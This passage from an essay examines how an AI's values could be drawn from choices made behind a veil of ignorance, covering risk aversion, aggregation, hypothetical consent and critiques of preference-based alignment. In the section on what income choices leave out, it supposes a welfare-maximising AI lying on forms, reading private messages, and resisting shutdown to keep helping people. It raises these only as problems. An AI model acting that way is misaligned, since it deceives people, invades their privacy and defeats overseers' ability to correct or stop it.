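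Suppose 90% of users rate one style of response at 0.9 and the other 10% rate it at 0.1, while a second style gets 0.6 from the majority and 0.5 from the minority. The first style has the higher average, 0.82 against 0.59, but maximin selects the second. This protects people with unusual preferences, who count as the "worst-off" group because of their low ratings but may be wealthy and not badly off in any other way.

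*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring the values behind people's choices. It gives each value its own score and each person a set of weights, which an algorithm estimates from what the person does. The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through Shanghai. The drivers' weights were hard to estimate because the values were correlated. If the safest route is usually also the most comfortable, choosing it doesn't show which quality the driver cares about. The researchers also acknowledge the general problem Gabriel raised, that many different goals can explain the same behaviour.

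### One answer and two decisions

The earlier choice between society A, with incomes of 20 and 100, and society B, with incomes of 40 and 60, shows how much this problem matters. A respondent who maximizes expected utility and chooses B has a relative risk aversion, r, above about 0.70.

Now suppose an AI uses that respondent's utility function to decide between two people, one with an income of 20 and the other with 100. It can add 10 to the poorer person's income or 40 to the richer person's. If r is 0.70, the richer person's gain in utility is about a third larger, so the AI helps the richer person. If r is 1, the poorer person's gain is about a fifth larger, so the AI helps the poorer person. The decision changes when r is about 0.88. A respondent who chose B could have an r above or below that, so the AI can't determine from the choice alone whom to help.

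A second question can narrow the range. Suppose the better-off half of society B has 54 instead of 60. Someone who still prefers B to A must have an r above about 0.88, and someone who now prefers A has an r between 0.70 and 0.88. The table shows the choices of people who follow different rules. The last column treats the two people as the whole society and shows whom each rule would have the AI help:

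| How the respondent chooses | A or B | A or B with 54 | Whom the AI should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, r = 0.5 | A | A | The richer person |
| Expected utility, r = 0.8 | B | A | The richer person |
| Expected utility, r = 1 | B | B | The poorer person |
| Expected utility, r = 2 | B | B | The poorer person |
| Linear utility, probabilities squared | B | B | The richer person |
| Maximin | B | B | The poorer person |

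The second question works only for people who go by expected utility. The person who squares probabilities, as Buchak allows, chooses B both times. A developer who assumed expected utility would conclude that this person's r is above 0.88 and have the AI help the poorer person, but the respondent's own rule favours helping the richer one. So to tell the two kinds of respondent apart, the developer also needs a question with small stakes, like the earlier one about 60 for everyone or 59 and 61.2.

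To separate dislike of risk from concern for others, the developer would still need to give respondents a matching gamble in which only their own payoff is at stake. If a respondent chooses the same way in the gamble and behind the veil, the developer has to decide whether the respondent's wish to insure themselves is a good enough reason to help someone who is already poor.

The developer could avoid all this by asking directly about the AI's decision, that is, whether the respondent would rather join a society where half have 30 and half have 100, or one where half have 20 and half have 140. The answer settles this case under every rule in the table, but an AI faces millions of different cases, and surveying people about each one before it acts is impractical.

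Someone must also choose how to combine the respondents' answers, and that choice can determine who gets the money even if everyone answered perfectly. Suppose three people have r values of 0.5, 0.8 and 2. The first two would have the AI help the richer person, and so would an AI that used the median, 0.8. An AI that used the mean, 1.1, would help the poorer person.

The function may also give absurd results outside the range of incomes that people considered. If r is 2, which is at the low end of the medians in the grandchild studies, raising one person's income from £1 to £2 a year counts for more than raising 10,000 people's incomes from £20,000 to any higher amount. Nobody in those studies chose between such options. An AI that maximised this function would first help anyone with a recorded income of £1, who is more likely to be a student supported by their parents, or a mistake in the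 data, than the poorest person in the country.

A cautious developer could give the AI the whole range for r, from 0.70 to 2, and have it act when every value in that range gave the same answer and otherwise ask a person. For example, the AI could decide alone whether to add 10 to the poorer person's income or 12 to the richer person's, because every value in the range would favour the poorer person.

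### What a choice about incomes leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of r would cover only a small part of how an AI should behave. An AI that runs a welfare office and maximises a function of people's incomes could raise the incomes of the poorest claimants by lying on their forms, or find unreported hardship by reading everyone's messages. The function includes the extra income but not the lies or the loss of privacy.

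Rawls's theory answers part of this problem by putting basic liberties ahead of economic gains. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) suggests that privacy may now belong among those liberties, since AI can track and influence people in new ways. But respondents who choose between income distributions don't give their views on liberties. A developer who wanted those views would have to ask, for instance, whether respondents would accept an AI that reads private messages if it also raised the lowest incomes.

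Adding the answers to the function as further terms could make matters worse. If a lie subtracts a fixed number of points, a large enough gain in income always justifies it. A rule that forbids lying doesn't have this problem. The two routes could therefore work together, with a written document ruling out some actions and a fitted function ranking the rest.

Obedience is the hardest thing to express as a function of incomes. An AI that maximises such a function has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't help anyone once it is off. Hibbard notes that agents which take account of their own vulnerability will act to protect themselves. In the October Model Spec, by contrast, OpenAI requires its models to support human attempts to correct or shut them down. A choice between societies A and B gives no guidance on whether an AI should obey an order that leaves the poor worse off.

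### Does a hypothetical agreement bind anyone?

Suppose the developer has solved these problems, and the AI takes help away from someone to give it to someone poorer. The first person objects. The developer replies that that person would have agreed to this if they hadn't known who they were.

Dworkin explained in 1973 why this reply isn't enough. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, not knowing it was valuable, but learns on Tuesday what it is worth. The owner's willingness to sell on Monday doesn't entitle a buyer to demand the painting for $100 on Wednesday. For Dworkin, a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so any obligation must come from something other than consent.

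Real experiments only partly avoid this objection. Their participants actually chose, but the people in the harvesting game agreed to a rule for a short game with a small bonus, not to let an AI divide hospital beds. They also couldn't agree to anything for the millions of people who weren't asked.

A defender of the veil can reply that the two cases differ. The painting's owner didn't know its value, which matters to whether $100 is a fair price. A player behind the veil doesn't know which field they will get, and that shouldn't affect which rule is fair. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the player's field is morally irrelevant. Most people would accept that when a computer assigns the fields at random. They may disagree if a player planted the trees, and then the hypothetical agreement won't persuade that player.

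Agreement also wouldn't make a principle right. Hibbard, who wants AI to rely on people's collective judgement, points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy and that slavery survived for most of a century under the American constitution. The veil gives some protection, since nobody who might turn out to be a slave has a selfish reason to vote for slavery. But a society that didn't regard slaves as people could exclude them from the positions its members might end up in, and those members could choose slavery behind the veil without risk to themselves.

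Inferring what is right from what people choose requires the further premise that whatever people choose under fair conditions is fair. Rawls designed the original position to make that premise plausible. In a survey, its plausibility would depend on the quality of the questions, the range of people included and the information they are given.

### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics reject preferences, however carefully collected, as the basis for an AI's values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a ranking of options doesn't capture what people's values mean to them, and that some values can't be measured on a single scale. It also argues that a rational person need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable.

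Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common it is to rely on preferences. They read 94 research papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 79% didn't define values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Most of the papers (91%) didn't identify whose values an AI should follow.

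These figures probably overstate the pattern in the field as a whole. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published up to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works, and those works are largely about training models on human preferences. The papers were also hard to judge, and pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Still, the sample includes much of the best-known work, and a developer who fitted a welfare function to choices made behind the veil would follow the same approach.

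The criticism applies fully to that function. Someone who fears poverty and someone who thinks large inequalities are unjust may both choose society B, and so get the same r. If the first person later learned that a good public insurance scheme had removed the risk, they might switch to A, while the second might not. *Full-Stack Alignment* argues more generally that a preference ranking can record what someone chose but not why.

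A written principle can include its reasons, so it is less exposed to this objection. But *Full-Stack Alignment* also criticises written principles, because ordinary text can mix values with slogans and leave their meaning unclear to a model. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to improve on this with Moral Graph Elicitation, the interview method mentioned earlier, which they tested on 500 Americans. Afterwards, 89% thought the resulting map of values was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. This is encouraging evidence of acceptance, but the participants judged the map, not the behaviour of an AI trained on it.

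Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to an AI's social role, which everyone with a stake in the AI should negotiate and accept. The veil could help people find a proposal to negotiate. For example, people who will share an assistant could consider what rule they would want if they didn't know whether they would be the busiest user, the least skilled or the one who pays. They could then argue about that rule knowing who they are, and reject it if they wish.

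### Fairness without a contract

The best defence of the veil relies on AI's role in major social institutions rather than on consent. Gabriel's 2022 essay starts from institutions such as courts, welfare systems and credit markets, which strongly affect people's lives and are hard to avoid. AI systems now help to decide who gets parole, benefits or a loan, so Gabriel argues that they must meet the same standards of justice as the institutions they belong to. People with different moral beliefs should be able to know and accept the principles behind these systems. A company's private goals aren't enough to justify them.

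On this view, a principle chosen behind the veil has authority because nobody could tailor it to their own advantage and because people can defend it to one another in public. Someone who loses help to a poorer person can object without breaking a promise, but merely preferring to have the help themselves doesn't give others a reason to change the rule.

Gabriel concludes from Rawls's theory that an AI that affects how a major institution distributes benefits should do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design would. Leaving them slightly better off than before isn't enough. He applies this most clearly to systems at the centre of the economy. Other AI systems must be compatible with just institutions, but they don't necessarily have to maximise the position of the worst-off. A benefits system would therefore have to meet this standard, but an assistant that helps one person write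 emails might not.

The need for public justification also favours a written principle over a fitted function. A government could publish a formula and its value of r, but few people could tell whether 0.8 or 1 was more just, even though the choice may determine who gets help. Citizens could understand and argue about a guaranteed minimum of £20,000.

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Geoff Keeling extend the argument from particular institutions to AI alignment in general. They argue that an AI can follow its user's intentions, or aim to be helpful, honest and harmless, and still treat other people in ways that nobody has justified to them. They propose aligning AI instead with the principles that a fair process would produce for each context. The process must therefore be fair. If a company chooses the respondents, the options and the wording, and then decides which results to adopt,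 the people affected can reasonably say that the process favoured the company.

A fair principle may also be more stable, because people who lose under it still have a reason to support it. The harvesting game gives some evidence of this for the prioritarian principle, though not for maximisation. But the players who kept supporting the prioritarian principle gave up no money by doing so, and people who lose a hospital place or a job would have much more reason to change their minds.

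If an elected government ran the welfare office, its legislature could debate a principle that people had chosen behind the veil and write it into law. Claimants could challenge the AI's decisions in court, and voters could replace the legislators who had passed the law. If a company adopted the same principle through an internal review, claimants and voters would have neither of these powers, even if the company's survey had been equally good.
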